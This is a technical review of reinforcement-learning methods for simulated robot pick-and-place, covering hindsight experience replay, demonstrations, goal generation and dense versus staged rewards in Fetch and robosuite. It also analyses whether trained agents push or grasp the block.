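| DDPG + FAHER | Wang and colleagues | 1 | 78% | 51% |
| DDPG without HER | Wang and colleagues | 1 | 7% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues propose ACDC, a method that changes which episodes the agent replays as its success rate improves. FAHER, an earlier method, groups failed goals into clusters. The FAHER agent is the weakest of those in the table that use relabelling, but even it must have lifted the block for about half of the goals that required lifting.

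Two of the rows give results for DDPG with HER, and they differ by more than 11 points. Wang and colleagues got the lower score despite training for 100,000 episodes, compared with Luu and Yoo's 30,000. The two papers used different implementations and averaged their final results differently. Small differences between papers are therefore weak evidence of how well a method teaches grasping.

*Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL* (2026) reports a success rate of about 97 percent for SAC with HER on version 4 of the task. If version 4 still uses the coin toss, the same calculation shows that this agent succeeded on at least 93 percent of the goals that required lifting. hhmm1122's version 4 agent, which trained for 1.5 million steps, or about ten and a half hours on an ordinary processor, succeeded 30 times in a row. An agent that only pushed would have about a 1 in 45 million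 chance of succeeding 30 times in a row.

These calculations apply only to the standard mix of goals, and researchers may use different goals under the same task name. *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation* (2019) contains results for "FetchPickAndPlace-v1" with every goal 45 cm above the table. Pushing cannot reach any of those goals, so a score of 50 percent there would not mean the same thing as 50 percent on the standard mix.

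### How trained agents reach the table goals

For most episodes, even a perfect success rate doesn't show whether the agent grasped the block. An agent could score 100 percent by pushing the block to all of the table goals and the lowest air goals, and grasping it only for the remaining 44 percent. An agent that grasped the block in every episode could get the same score.

Luu and Yoo's "mixture of grasping, slipping, and rolling" is still the only published description of the behaviour, and its origin is uncertain. Their task descriptions closely follow those of Plappert and colleagues, including the sentence that the learned behaviour in FetchPush is "usually a mixture of pushing and rolling". Plappert and colleagues have no such sentence for pick-and-place. Luu and Yoo may have added one after watching their own agents, or they may have adapted the sentence about pushing.

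When the goal is on the table, the agent might either push the block or grasp it. It has successful pushes to learn from first, because HER's early examples of success are all pushes. But the same neural network handles every goal, so once it has learned to grasp the block for a goal 10 cm up, it may well do the same for a goal at 0 cm, particularly if holding the block makes it easier to stop in the right place. The agent may also combine the two, closing its fingers around the block and dragging it along the table.

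*Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL* comes closest to studying the gripper separately. In one variant, a second neural network decides whether to grasp, while the SAC policy controls only the arm's movement. In another, a symbolic component sets the gripper command at every step. Both variants reached the same success rate as the ordinary agent in about half the training, averaged over three runs. This suggests that learning when to close the fingers is a large part of the difficulty, though having the policy output three action numbers instead of four may also have made learning easier in general. The comparison concerns training speed, and agents with equal final success rates could still reach the table goals in different ways.

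Checking whether an agent pushes or grasps the block when the goal is on the table would take little extra work, because the simulator already reports the block's height and each finger's position at every step. The centre of a 5 cm cube rises by about 1 cm when the cube rolls over an edge, and by 1.8 cm when it balances on a corner. If the block rises more than 2 cm during an episode with a table goal, the agent has almost certainly lifted it. If the block stays lower, the gap between the fingers can help to tell pushing from dragging. Fingers that push while closed have almost no gap between them, whereas fingers that hold the block stay about 5 cm apart even though the agent keeps telling them to close. Plappert and colleagues ran 190 test episodes after each epoch. About 95 episodes in a set that size would have table goals, which is enough to tell an agent that usually pushes from one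 that usually grasps.

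## Training without table goals or a starting grasp

An agent can't push an object to a goal in the air, but setting goals there doesn't teach it to grasp. OpenAI's researchers helped their agents with a recorded grasp in 2017 and with table goals in 2018. In other experiments without either aid, plain HER nearly always failed to learn pick-and-place. The agents that succeeded had demonstrations, easier goals to practise on, or a better way of exploring.

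### HER with neither aid

*Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* reported an early result of this kind when its HER baseline failed. Nair and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of achieving a first grasp. They argue that if the robot grasped the block even a small fraction of the time, it would learn with HER to grasp reliably and reach goals in the air, but random actions almost never produce a grasp. They add that carrying the block is not the hard part, since pick-and-place is the easiest of the three original HER tasks when starting from a grasp.

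In *Follow the Object*, Kilinc and Montana (2020) trained one HER agent on the standard mix of goals and another on a version of the task that no longer forced some of the goals onto the table. They then tested both agents on both versions.

| Training version | Success on the standard version | Success on the changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard mix of goals | 100% | 90% |
| No forced table goals, wider area | Failed | Failed |

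A policy trained with HER reached 90 percent on the changed version, so the second agent's problem was in learning the skill. That agent failed even on the standard version, where pushing alone can reach up to 56 percent, so it had apparently not learned to push reliably. This is consistent with the mismatch between practised and relabelled goals that Tomar and colleagues describe.

This comes closest to testing the effect of table goals alone, but Kilinc and Montana also let the block and the goal appear outside the usual square around the gripper. That can put them farther apart, which may account for part of the failure. If the goal heights still started at table level, about one goal in nine remained low enough to reach by pushing, which was too few for the agent to start learning.

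Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, found that as they raised the goals, HER could no longer learn the task in a reasonable time. This suggests that the first grasp is not the only obstacle, because a robot that is already holding a block can keep raising it. Pitis and colleagues attribute the failure to the gap between the positions the block reaches early in training and the goal positions. An accidental lift of a few centimetres helps the agent learn to reach a low goal but helps little with one at 40 cm.

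Air goals make grasping hard to discover, but some versions of HER can still learn it. With all goals between 20 and 45 cm high, Pitis and colleagues found that HER had some success when it replayed unusual episodes more often. But *Complex Robotic Manipulation via Graph-Based Hindsight Goal Generation* (2020) reports that HER failed with air goals even when it favoured episodes in which the object gained energy.

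### Demonstrations

Nair and colleagues solved the problem by giving the agent demonstrations of grasping. People wearing virtual-reality equipment controlled the simulated robot and recorded 100 demonstrations for each task. The demonstrations did not all have to succeed. In the sliding task only 7 of the 100 did, but HER could relabel the others as successes at different goals. The full method adds four things to DDPG with HER.

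1. **A second replay buffer.** The demonstrations go into a buffer of their own. Each training update uses 1,024 samples of the agent's own experience and 128 from the demonstrations, so the critic sees successful grasps from the start.
2. **An imitation loss.** For each demonstration sample, the algorithm measures the squared difference between the policy's action and the demonstrator's, and changes the policy to reduce it. The usual updates towards actions that the critic rates highly continue alongside.
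3. **A filter.** The imitation loss applies only where the critic rates the demonstrator's action above the policy's own. In symbols, the loss is the sum of ‖π(s) − a‖² over the demonstration samples for which Q(s, a) > Q(s, π(s)), where s is the state, a the demonstrator's action, π(s) the policy's action and Q the critic's estimate.
4. **Resets.** Some training episodes begin from a randomly chosen moment in a demonstration, with the demonstration's final state as the goal. The 2017 recorded grasp was a single state of this kind.

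The researchers considered the resets optional and left them out of the pick-and-place experiment. The agent still learned the task in about a million steps, roughly six hours of robot time, while HER alone never succeeded. Demonstrations also made learning about four times as fast in pushing and twice as fast in sliding, both of which HER could already solve alone.

The filter stops the demonstration from influencing the policy once the critic rates the policy's own action higher. The agent could therefore abandon the demonstrated grasp if the goal were on the table and a push were quicker. In this experiment, the goals were in the air, so pushing could not replace grasping.

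The detailed comparisons use block stacking. Stacking two blocks takes one pick-and-place movement, since the bottom block is already in position, and each further block takes one more. The agent receives the sparse reward only when every block is in place, whereas the "step" reward rises by 1 for each block at its goal.

| Blocks and reward | Demonstrations, no resets | Demonstrations and resets | Imitation only | HER only | Imitation, then HER |
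|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, sparse | 99% | 97% | 65% | 0% | 65% |
| 3, sparse | 99% | 89% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| 4, sparse | 1% | 54% | – | – | – |
| 4, step | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5, step | 49% | 50% | – | – | – |
| 6, step | 4% | 32% | – | – | – |

The two-block task is the closest to ordinary pick-and-place. HER alone never succeeded at it, and a policy that only imitated the demonstrations succeeded about two-thirds of the time. Training that policy further with HER did not improve it. Nair and colleagues explain that the critic was still untrained, so its inaccurate estimates destroyed the imitated skill in the first epoch. An agent that can already grasp may therefore lose the skill even when no easier solution is available.

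The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. On three blocks with the sparse reward, the agent never succeeded without HER, despite having the demonstrations. It took about twice as long to learn without the imitation loss, and it also learned more slowly without the filter. On four blocks with the step reward, the agent without the imitation loss never finished the tower. It stopped after adding one block, much like an agent that stalls at pushing, apparently because another attempt might knock down the blocks it had already placed.

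Resets lowered success slightly with two blocks and more clearly with three. With four blocks, they helped under the sparse reward but hurt under the step reward, and with six they helped again. The evidence for the tallest towers is weak because the researchers ran each method five times on three blocks, twice on four and five, and only once on six. The percentages are also the best each run achieved during training (the median where there were several runs), so they give little indication of how stable the agents were.

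### Intermediate goals

*Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation* offers a way to train without demonstrations, which require a person who can do the task. Ren, Dong and colleagues placed the block along one edge of the usual 30 cm square and every pick-and-place goal above the opposite edge, at a height of 45 cm. The block therefore had to travel at least 54 cm in a straight line. Plain HER would set these distant goals from the first episode, whereas hindsight goal generation (HGG) sets goals at positions that the block has already visited and that lie closer to the real goals.

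To choose them, HGG draws a batch of 50 or 100 real goals, then matches each one with a different past episode and a position that the block reached in it. It looks for the set of matches with the lowest total cost, where the cost of one match is

|real goal − past position| − V / L + c × |difference between the block's starting positions|.

V is the critic's estimate of the return from trying to reach the past position. It is negative, and lower for positions that are harder to reach, so subtracting it adds a penalty. The constants L and c set the weights given to difficulty and the starting position. With the researchers' settings, the penalty for a position estimated to be unreachable is a fifth of the greatest distance between any two goals. Allowing only one position per episode prevents the whole batch from coming from a single lucky attempt.

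Suppose the real goal is 30 cm across the table from the block and 45 cm up. The block starts 54 cm from the goal, and the spot on the table directly below the goal is 45 cm from it. The first term therefore favours episodes in which the agent pushed the block towards that spot. Once the block is there, pushing cannot bring it any closer, but lifting it 10 cm cuts the distance to 35 cm. A single accidental lift can then become the agent's next practice goal.

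Ren and colleagues saw this order in training. In their visualisation of the pick-and-place goals, HGG first led the agent to the block, then had it push the block underneath the real goal, and finally had it pick the block up. This supports the idea that pushing is a step towards grasping more directly than the learning speeds on the standard task do. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, found the same order in a different simulated task, where the robot had to move a block from one bin to another. They gave their agent one difficult goal, with no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals. Before it ever completed the task, it learned to move its hand, then to push the block and then to pick it up. A different learning algorithm can evidently find the grasp without any of the aids described here.

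HGG takes its goals from positions the block has already reached, so at first they are all at table height, apart from some random noise the researchers added. It therefore doesn't generate the first lift, but it does change how often the agent handles the block and how quickly the agent follows up a lucky lift.

Over ten runs per task, HGG did substantially better than HER on four of eight simulated tasks. It did about as well as HER on the other four, which Ren and colleagues describe as too simple or too difficult to separate the methods. The result for pick-and-place is clearer in the later graph-based study, which tested both methods with goals in the air and no obstacles. Over five runs each, HGG learned the task and HER failed.

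Pitis and colleagues also had the agent practise on positions it had already reached, but at first they ignored the real goals when choosing them. Their method takes 100 past positions of the block and picks the one in the least visited region. Each time the agent reaches its practice goal, it acts more randomly for the rest of the episode so that it might reach new positions. Positions above the table are rare early in training, so a lucky lift soon becomes a practice goal here too. A second version of the method switches to the real goals as the agent's range grows to include them. Both versions solved pick-and-place with goals 20 to 45 cm high, and HER did not.

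However, rare positions are not always useful. In the Fetch tasks, the agent often knocked the block onto the floor, and this gave it practice goals that were very hard to reach again. The agents reached only about half of the goals they set themselves.

### Imagined motion and reused skills

HGG can't set a goal well above the table until the robot has lifted the block, but the method in *Follow the Object* can. Kilinc and Montana first trained the block to move to the goal by itself in the simulator, without a robot. They then trained a model to predict where the block would be after any number of steps along its path. When the goal is in the air, the path leads upwards, so the robot can practise with a goal slightly above the table before it has lifted anything.

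At first, the robot's practice goals are only a step or two along the path. Whenever it succeeds at the farthest permitted point in more than 25 percent of tests, the limit moves one step farther. Practice goals are drawn from the whole permitted stretch, because otherwise the robot tended to forget the easier ones. One episode in five uses the real goal. The robot learned both versions of pick-and-place listed in the table above, though it learned the standard one slightly more slowly than HER did. It also learned six harder pushing and pick-and-place tasks, and HER failed to learn most of them.

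In *Learning and reusing primitive behaviours to improve Hindsight Experience Replay sample efficiency* (2023), Roldan Sanchez, Wang and colleagues instead reused a policy that could already move the closed gripper to any point. During training, this policy suggested movements towards the block and the goal, and the critic chose between those and the new policy's own action. In FetchPush, the agent reached 90 percent success after about 25 policy updates, while HER needed 70. On standard pick-and-place, it needed about 150 and HER needed 180. Knowing how to reach the block cut training by almost two thirds for pushing but only a sixth for pick-and-place, which suggests that most of the difficulty in pick-and-place comes after the gripper reaches the block.

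Roldan Sanchez and colleagues reached about 95 percent success on a version with an obstacle between the block and the goal, while HER failed completely. But for this task they reused a policy that had already learned pick-and-place on the standard mix of goals, so the new agent did not have to discover grasping and had benefited indirectly from the table goals.

Rewarding the agent for reaching the block may not be enough either. In *Enabling Option Learning in Sparse Rewards with Hindsight Experience Replay*, Romio, Melchiades and colleagues (2026) trained agents that learn several sub-policies and switch between them. They added a reward for having the gripper close to the object and substitute goals based on where the gripper had been. On the standard mix of goals, success in pick-and-place rose from at most 13 percent with ordinary HER to as much as 42 percent. An episode counted as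 a success if the block ended within 7 cm of the goal, so perfect pushing would have succeeded about 58 percent of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 7/45), and the best agent may never have grasped the block. The added reward does not favour grasping, because a gripper is also close to the block when pushing it.

A more direct solution is to handle the grasp for the agent. *Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL* tests a variant in which a hand-written rule controls the fingers. This agent learned faster, but it also trained on the standard mix of goals, so the result does not show whether the rule could replace table goals.

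Starting grasps are also still used. *Support2Sim* (2026), which builds simulated scenes from real ones, begins 15 percent of its training episodes with the robot already holding the object and another 10 percent with the robot holding it above the goal. Another 15 percent begin with the hand just above the point where it should grasp, and the remaining 60 percent begin from an ordinary scene.

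## Rewards that track distance in the Fetch task

Demonstrations, practice goals and starting grasps all compensate for the sparse reward, which doesn't show an untrained agent where to move the block. A dense reward does, because it rises as the block gets closer to the goal. But it also rewards pushing when the goal is in the air, because pushing the block along the table can bring it closer to the goal. In published experiments with dense rewards, some agents learned to lift the block and others learned not to touch it.

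### How pushing earns reward for an air goal

In the dense version of the pick-and-place task, the Farama Foundation defines the reward at each step as the negative distance between the block and the goal, in metres:

r = −|object − goal|.

Suppose the goal is 20 cm higher than the block and 20 cm to its side. The distance is √(0.20² + 0.20²) = 0.283 m, so the agent starts with a reward of −0.283 per step. If it pushes the block directly under the goal, the distance falls to 0.20 m and the reward rises to −0.20. The sparse reward would be −1 in both positions.

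In the earlier worked example, the push takes 12 steps, and the block moves during the last 6. When grasping, the agent takes 12 steps to get hold of the block, then carries it for 8 steps to the table goal or 13 steps to the air goal.

| Behaviour | Table goal | Same goal, 20 cm higher |
|---|---|---|
| Push along the table | −1.7 | −10.6 |
| Grasp and carry | −3.1 | −5.1 |
| Leave the block alone | −10.0 | −14.1 |

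As under the sparse reward, the best behaviour is to push the block for the table goal and grasp it for the air goal. Pushing towards the air goal earned no more than leaving the block alone under the sparse reward, but under the dense reward it raises the return from −14.1 to −10.6, almost 40 percent of the improvement that a successful grasp would bring. OpenAI's 2017 remedy of raising the goals therefore doesn't make pushing worthless if the reward is dense.

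The reward gained by pushing depends on where the goal is. If the goal is z cm above the block and x cm to the side, pushing can reduce the distance from √(x² + z²) to z. This is a 68 percent reduction for a goal 10 cm up and 30 cm to the side, but only 3 percent for a goal 40 cm up and 10 cm to the side.

### Stalling underneath the goal

Once the block is directly below the goal, any further push moves it away, so the agent can improve only by lifting it. One advantage of the dense reward here is that it rises by 0.01 as soon as the agent lifts the block one centimetre, whereas the sparse reward stays at −1 until the block is within tolerance.

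Grasping is the difficult step because, as with the sparse reward, closing the fingers around the block earns nothing by itself. The agent has to complete the grasp by chance before the reward can guide the lift.

Failed attempts can also reduce the agent's reward. If the agent tries to grasp the block below the goal and knocks it 10 cm aside with 30 steps left, the distance rises from 20 to 22.4 cm, which lowers the total reward over the rest of the episode by about 0.7. If it instead lifts the block by 5 cm and drops it back in place after 5 steps, it gains 0.25. About three such lifts would make up for one knock, but knocks are probably much more common early in training. On average, trying to grasp may then be worse than leaving the block where it is, even though a complete grasp would cut the loss in half.

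This trap is weak, however. Knocking the block 2 cm aside lowers the total reward by only 0.03 over the same 30 steps, so an agent whose failed attempts move the block only slightly can keep trying while losing little reward.

### The shaped rewards of 2017

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested distance-based rewards, which they call shaped rewards, on their original pushing, sliding and pick-and-place tasks. They used the formula

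r = λ |goal − object before the action|ᵖ − |goal − object after the action|ᵖ

and tried λ = 0 and 1 and p = 1 and 2. With λ = 0, the agent earns more the closer the object is to the goal. The combination of λ = 0 and p = 1 gives the dense reward that OpenAI released a year later. With λ = 1, the agent is paid only for progress, and without discounting its rewards add up to the difference between the starting and final distances, each raised to the power p.

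Squaring the distance separates its horizontal and vertical parts, since the squared distance is x² + z². With λ = 1 and p = 2, pushing the block in the worked example to the point directly below the goal earns 0.04, and lifting it to the goal earns another 0.04, so an agent that only pushes can collect half of the total reward.

Neither DDPG alone nor DDPG with HER solved any of the three tasks with any of these rewards. The negative squared distance (λ = 0, p = 2) did best. Training also failed when the researchers rescaled the distances to match the range of the sparse reward, capped large distances, or added a term that drew the gripper towards the object.

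Stalling under a goal in the air cannot explain all of this, because the pushing and sliding goals were on the table. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest two other causes.

The distance reward differs from the success condition, which checks only whether the object is within tolerance of the goal at the end. An agent that always leaves the box 8 cm from the goal, just outside the 7 cm tolerance used in 2017, gets a final reward of −0.08 and never succeeds. An agent that puts the box exactly on the goal in half of its episodes and leaves it 20 cm away in the rest gets −0.10 on average, but succeeds half the time. Training on distance would favour the first agent.

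The other suggested cause is that shaped rewards discourage exploration by penalizing mistakes, such as moving the box in the wrong direction. An agent that can't yet control the box may learn not to touch it at all. The researchers saw this in some of their experiments but do not say in which tasks or how often.

An agent that can't control which way it knocks the box can get more reward by not touching it. Suppose the goal is on the table, 20 cm from the box, and the agent knocks the box 10 cm in a random direction. Some knocks bring the box closer to the goal, but averaged over all directions, the squared distance rises from 400 to 500 cm², which lowers the reward. Under the sparse reward, a bad knock usually makes no difference, because the agent was already getting −1.

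Andrychowicz and colleagues conclude that general-purpose shaping does not work well, "at least in the simple forms" they tried. They note that successful manipulation projects without demonstrations usually had more complicated rewards, citing a brick-stacking project whose cost function had five carefully weighted terms. They accept that some reward would make each task easy, but argue that finding it may be as much work as programming the movement by hand.

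### Dense and sparse rewards compared in 2018

Plappert and colleagues also trained DDPG with and without HER on the public Fetch tasks using the dense reward. This time DDPG with HER did learn from the dense reward, though it performed better with the sparse one. DDPG without HER usually learned more easily from the dense reward. In its release post, OpenAI encouraged researchers to use the sparse version, which it considered more realistic for robotics.

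The dense reward used in 2018 was one of the four that had failed in 2017, so the formula alone cannot have caused the earlier failure. Longer training doesn't explain the difference either, because the 2018 agents trained for fewer episodes. For pick-and-place, the researchers had also changed the goals, the tolerance and the starting states, and they did not test which differences mattered.

Plappert and colleagues believe sparse rewards work better with HER for two reasons, one of which is that the critic is easier to train. It only has to distinguish successful states from failed ones, whereas with a dense reward it has to predict a complicated function of distances and, in OpenAI's robot-hand tasks, rotations. The Fetch goals involve no rotation, so this should matter less for them.

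They also believe that a dense reward "biases the policy towards a specific strategy". Their example is an object that the robot should first grasp properly and then rotate. The robot gets a dense reward for turning the object towards the goal straight away, even if a proper grasp would work better in the long run. The same argument applies to pick-and-place. In the worked example, the agent that pushes starts to get more reward after 6 steps, while the agent that grasps first does so only after 12.

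The researchers did not test either explanation. Their results are success rates, which do not show how the agents moved the block. To test the idea about strategy, they could have counted how often the block left the table under each reward. If a dense reward favours the direct route, agents trained on it should lift the block less often when the goal is on the table. An agent that always stalled underneath its air goals would also level off at about 56 percent success, the most that pushing can achieve on the standard mix of goals.

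### How HER can turn lifting into a mistake

Combining HER with a dense reward creates another problem, which *Solving the Real Robot Challenge using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Roldan Sanchez et al., 2021) describes for a different robot. If the agent accidentally lifts a block by 5 cm and drops it, HER will probably choose a substitute goal on the table. When the algorithm recalculates a distance-based reward for that goal, the steps with the block in the air get lower rewards than those with it lying still, so the agent learns to avoid lifting.

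McCarthy and colleagues were training a three-fingered robot to carry a cube through a series of positions in space. In early experiments, they found that ordinary HER was slow to learn to lift the cube, especially if the goals were always in the air. They therefore split the reward into two parts:

- **Horizontal position.** The agent receives 0 if the cube is within 2 cm of the goal horizontally and −1 otherwise. HER can replace this part of the goal.
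- **Height.** The agent receives a penalty of 20 times the vertical distance to the goal, or 10 times if the cube is too high. HER leaves the goal's height unchanged, so it never counts a lift towards an air goal as a mistake.

The agent can still earn reward by pushing. The researchers intended this, because they expected it to learn to push first and then discover more easily, by chance, how to lift the cube. But pushing can't reduce the height penalty. If distances are in metres, the penalty for a cube lying directly beneath a goal 10 cm up is still 2 points per step, twice the penalty for being in the wrong place horizontally. In simulation, this method converged in about two-thirds of the time HER needed with an ordinary sparse reward, and the agents learned to pinch the cube between two fingertips or cradle it between the robot's arms.

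The researchers entered their main policy, which pinched the cube, in a robotics competition that scored entries by the accumulated distance between the cube and its goals, weighting horizontal and vertical error equally. They also trained a policy that ignored height and only pushed the cube along the floor. The results are a rare measurement of how well pushing does under a distance-based score. In simulation, the pushing policy scored about −20,300 and the pinching policy about −6,200. On the real robot, the pushing policy scored about −22,100 in the researchers' own tests. In the official round, the pinching policy won with −11,586, the runner-up scored −14,714 and the third-placed entry −29,333. The pushing policy never tried to lift the cube, but it could have come third of the six listed entries if it had repeated its real-robot score in the official round.

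### Penalties for each direction

In *Reward Engineering for Object Pick and Place Training*, Nagpal, Unni Krishnan and Yu (2020) tried to speed up learning on Fetch pick-and-place by adding penalties to the default reward. They trained DDPG with HER for 1,000 epochs on each of four rewards.

| Reward | Added penalty | Convergence (epochs) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | None | About 650 |
| Height first | Distance from the goal, mainly vertical | About 500 |
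| All directions | Distance along x, y and z, weighted 10, 5 and 1 | About 400 |
| One direction at a time | Fixed penalties of 5, 2.5 and 1 while x, y and z differ from the goal | About 700 |

The fastest reward cut training by 38 percent, which Nagpal and colleagues round up to "almost halve" in their abstract. They give one approximate figure for each reward and no spread between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

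In the abstract, Nagpal and colleagues also say that the default reward uses the distance between the target and the robot's gripper. This is wrong, because both the sparse and the dense reward use the block's position, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation. Elsewhere in the paper, they correctly call the default reward sparse, but they give the reward for success as +1 when it is 0.

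This confusion matters because they also describe the added penalties as depending on the gripper's distance from the goal. If so, an agent could avoid the penalties by moving an empty gripper to the goal, and only the default part of the reward would depend on the block. If the penalties used the block's position instead, the reward that trained fastest mostly encouraged pushing. For a block 20 cm away along the x axis and 20 cm below the goal, the weighted penalty would be 10 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.2. Pushing the block underneath the goal would remove 2.0 of this, or 91 percent, without any lifting, yet training still converged sooner than with the default reward.

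Nagpal and colleagues also report that, with the default reward, the gripper tended to press down on the table when the block or the goal was on it. They added the vertical penalty to stop this, and the gripper then stayed slightly farther from the table at the goal. Pressing on the table doesn't necessarily mean pushing the block, since the gripper also has to go down to table height to grasp it. But it is another behaviour that the sparse reward neither favours nor penalises.

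The reward for moving in one direction at a time was meant to produce a path with right-angled turns. In the first attempt, the penalties were so large that the robot avoided vertical movement altogether. Nagpal and colleagues explain that the heavy penalty for straying from the other two coordinates limited exploration. A robot that does not move vertically cannot lift a block, so a badly weighted distance penalty can rule out picking up the block even though the goal requires it. After the researchers divided the penalties by ten, the path had the intended turns. The gripper matched the goal's x coordinate after about 12 steps, compared with about 20 under the other rewards, and only then moved much vertically. For the reward that covered all directions, they had to multiply the penalties by ten.

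### The same reward with better exploration

If agents fail under a dense reward only because they never discover the grasp, better exploration should solve the problem without a new reward. A small test on doctoral researcher Baptista's website gives a first hint. *Fetch Robot* compares SAC with PPO, an algorithm that learns only from episodes collected by its current policy. SAC, which explores more, learned the task with the dense reward, but PPO did not. When Baptista added a reward for bringing the gripper close to the block, SAC got stuck on that part and no longer learned the task. He ran each combination only three times, without tuning the settings, and draws no firm conclusions.

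*Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) provides a better comparison. The researchers trained several methods on the Fetch pushing and pick-and-place tasks with the reward d₀ − d, where d is the block's current distance from the goal and d₀ is its distance at the start. Leaving the block alone therefore earns 0. Their own method adds random noise to the reward and gradually reduces the noise to zero, so that the agent tries a wider range of behaviour early in training. The other methods add noise to the neural network or give a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The researchers used five random seeds and tested the final agents 100 times.

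| Method | Return, pushing | Return, pick-and-place |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 13.40 | 0.07 |
| PPO | 12.39 | 0.07 |
| Noise in the network (NoisyNet) | 14.91 | 0.08 |
| SAC with reward noise | 18.11 | 19.01 |
| PPO with reward noise | 17.37 | 21.90 |
| Novelty bonus (NovelD) | 17.15 | 22.65 |
| Learned reward and novelty bonus (ExploRS) | 19.87 | 23.54 |
| Novelty bonus (RND) | 19.07 | 24.50 |

Plain SAC and PPO made good progress on the pushing task but almost none on pick-and-place. They probably hardly moved the block at all, like the agents in 2017 that learned not to touch the box. If they had pushed the block underneath the goal and stalled there, they would have earned far more than 0.07 (about 3.5 in the worked example). An average near zero could also come from gains and losses that cancel out, but it would be a coincidence for three methods to end up so close to the same value that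 way.

Five of the six methods with extra exploration did learn, and most of them probably learned to lift. If the goal is a horizontal distance x from the block and a height z above it, pushing can bring the block closer by at most √(x² + z²) − z. This is less than x, the most that pushing can gain when the goal is on the table. If the two tasks had the same layout and episode length, an agent that only pushed should therefore earn less in pick-and-place than in the pushing task. Yet four of the methods earned between 21.90 and 24.50 in pick-and-place, more than any method earned in the pushing task. Ma and colleagues report returns but not success rates, and they don't describe how the agents moved the block.

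The effect of the dense reward itself is harder to isolate. With a sparse reward of 1 for each step at the goal, plain SAC averaged 11 steps per episode there in pick-and-place, although results varied widely. With the dense reward, the same algorithm made almost no progress, so information about distance may have made learning harder. *Support2Sim* also compares dense and sparse rewards while keeping the rest of its PPO training the same, but its dense reward has separate stages for grasping and lifting, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance.

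## robosuite: separate rewards for reaching, grasping and lifting

The Fetch rewards depend only on where the block is, so closing the fingers around it adds no reward by itself. robosuite, a package of simulated robot tasks, offers a staged reward that gives separate amounts for reaching an object, grasping it and lifting it. *robosuite* (Zhu, Wong and colleagues, 2020) presented version 1.0 with nine standard tasks, which run in the same physics engine as Fetch. The two relevant here are Lift, in which a robot arm raises a cube off a table, and PickPlace, in which it moves objects from one bin into others.

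With the staged reward, an agent in PickPlace receives at least three and a half times as much per step for grasping an object as for pushing it around. None of the robosuite results discussed here shows an agent pushing an object to its goal. The calculations below therefore show what the reward permits, and the behaviour of trained agents is covered after them.

### Success in Lift and PickPlace

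In Lift, the cube starts at a random position on the table, and the robot succeeds by raising it above a certain height. *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* (2020), a paper on reward shaping that uses the task, gives this height as 4 cm above the table. Lift has no target position, so moving the cube sideways doesn't help. Sideways movement alone was also not enough in OpenAI's 2017 version of pick-and-place, where every goal was in the air.

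PickPlace has four objects (milk, bread, cereal and a can), which start at random positions in a bin in front of the arm. Each object has its own container next to the bin. Easier versions, such as PickPlaceCan, use a single object. An object counts as finished when it is in its container. robosuite's documentation lists a function for checking this, "not_in_bin", which takes the object's position and the bin's number as inputs. As in Fetch, the check does not depend on how the object got there.

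Pushing is much harder in the bin than on an open table because an object pushed along the floor stops at the wall. To get it out without holding it, the robot would have to tip it over the wall, scoop it up or hit it hard enough to knock it out, and the object would then have to land in the right one of four containers. Zhu and colleagues do not give the height of the walls, so it is hard to say how difficult tipping would be.

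The walls do not always stop objects in the simulator either. For a course project, *Solving the Pick-and-Place Environment in Robosuite*, two students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology trained agents on PickPlace and saw one robot throw objects so fast that some "glitch through corners". They do not report that any object reached its container this way, but one that did would have received the same success reward as a careful placement.

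### What each stage pays

robosuite's users can switch the staged reward on with a setting called reward shaping, which is off by default in Lift. For PickPlace, the documentation gives these amounts for each step, before any scaling:

| Stage | Reward | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0 to 0.1 | Rises as the gripper gets closer to the nearest object |
| Grasping | 0.35 | The gripper is grasping an object |
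| Lifting | 0.35 to 0.5 | The object is grasped; rises with its height |
| Hovering | 0.5 to 0.7 | The object is lifted; rises as it gets closer to its container |
| Finished | 1 per object | The object is in its correct container |

Until the object is in its container, the agent receives only the largest of the first four amounts, according to the documentation, although the Karlsruhe students describe the stages as adding up. A robot that holds an object at full height therefore gets 0.5 per step, not 0.1 + 0.35 + 0.5. In the version with four objects, robosuite divides the reward by 4, so each finished object contributes 0.25 per step and the highest possible reward is still 1.

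Lift adds the rewards for its stages. The agent gets up to 1 for reaching, 0.25 for grasping and 1 for lifting. Lift then divides the sum by 2.25, so the highest possible reward is 1.

The documentation gives ranges for reaching but no formula. *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* uses the following one for Lift:

reaching reward = 1 − tanh(10d),

where d is the distance in metres between the centre of the gripper and the centre of the block. The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so the reward is highest when the two centres coincide and fades quickly with distance. At 20 cm it is 0.04, at 10 cm 0.24, at 5 cm 0.54 and at 1 cm 0.90.

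This formula rewards the agent for moving from a pushing position to a grasping position. When the closed fingers are behind the block, the gripper's centre might be 4 cm from the block's centre, which earns a reward of 0.62. If the agent opens the fingers and lowers them around the block, the distance falls towards zero and the reward rises towards 1. Because the reward keeps rising over the last few centimetres, it clearly favours grasping, unlike Romio and colleagues' reward for having the gripper near the object.

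Small changes to the reward amounts can weaken the incentive to close the fingers. In the dense reward of *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, grasping the block gives 1, but holding an open gripper 1 cm from the block's centre already gives 0.90, whereas the standard version adds 0.25 for the grasp. The paper's "sparse" reward gives 1 for touching the block, 1.25 for grasping it and 2.25 for lifting it. An agent that pushed the block around the table would receive 80 percent of the reward for grasping it, as long as it stayed in contact.

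### Touching, pushing and lifting compared

Suppose an agent reaches the object after 50 steps of a 500-step episode and then does one thing for the remaining 450. The table shows what it could earn in the single-object version of PickPlace with reward shaping on, excluding the small reward from the first 50 steps.

| Behaviour | PickPlace, per step | PickPlace, 450 steps | Lift, per step |
|---|---|---|---|
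| Touch without grasping | Up to 0.10 | Up to 45 | Up to 0.44 |
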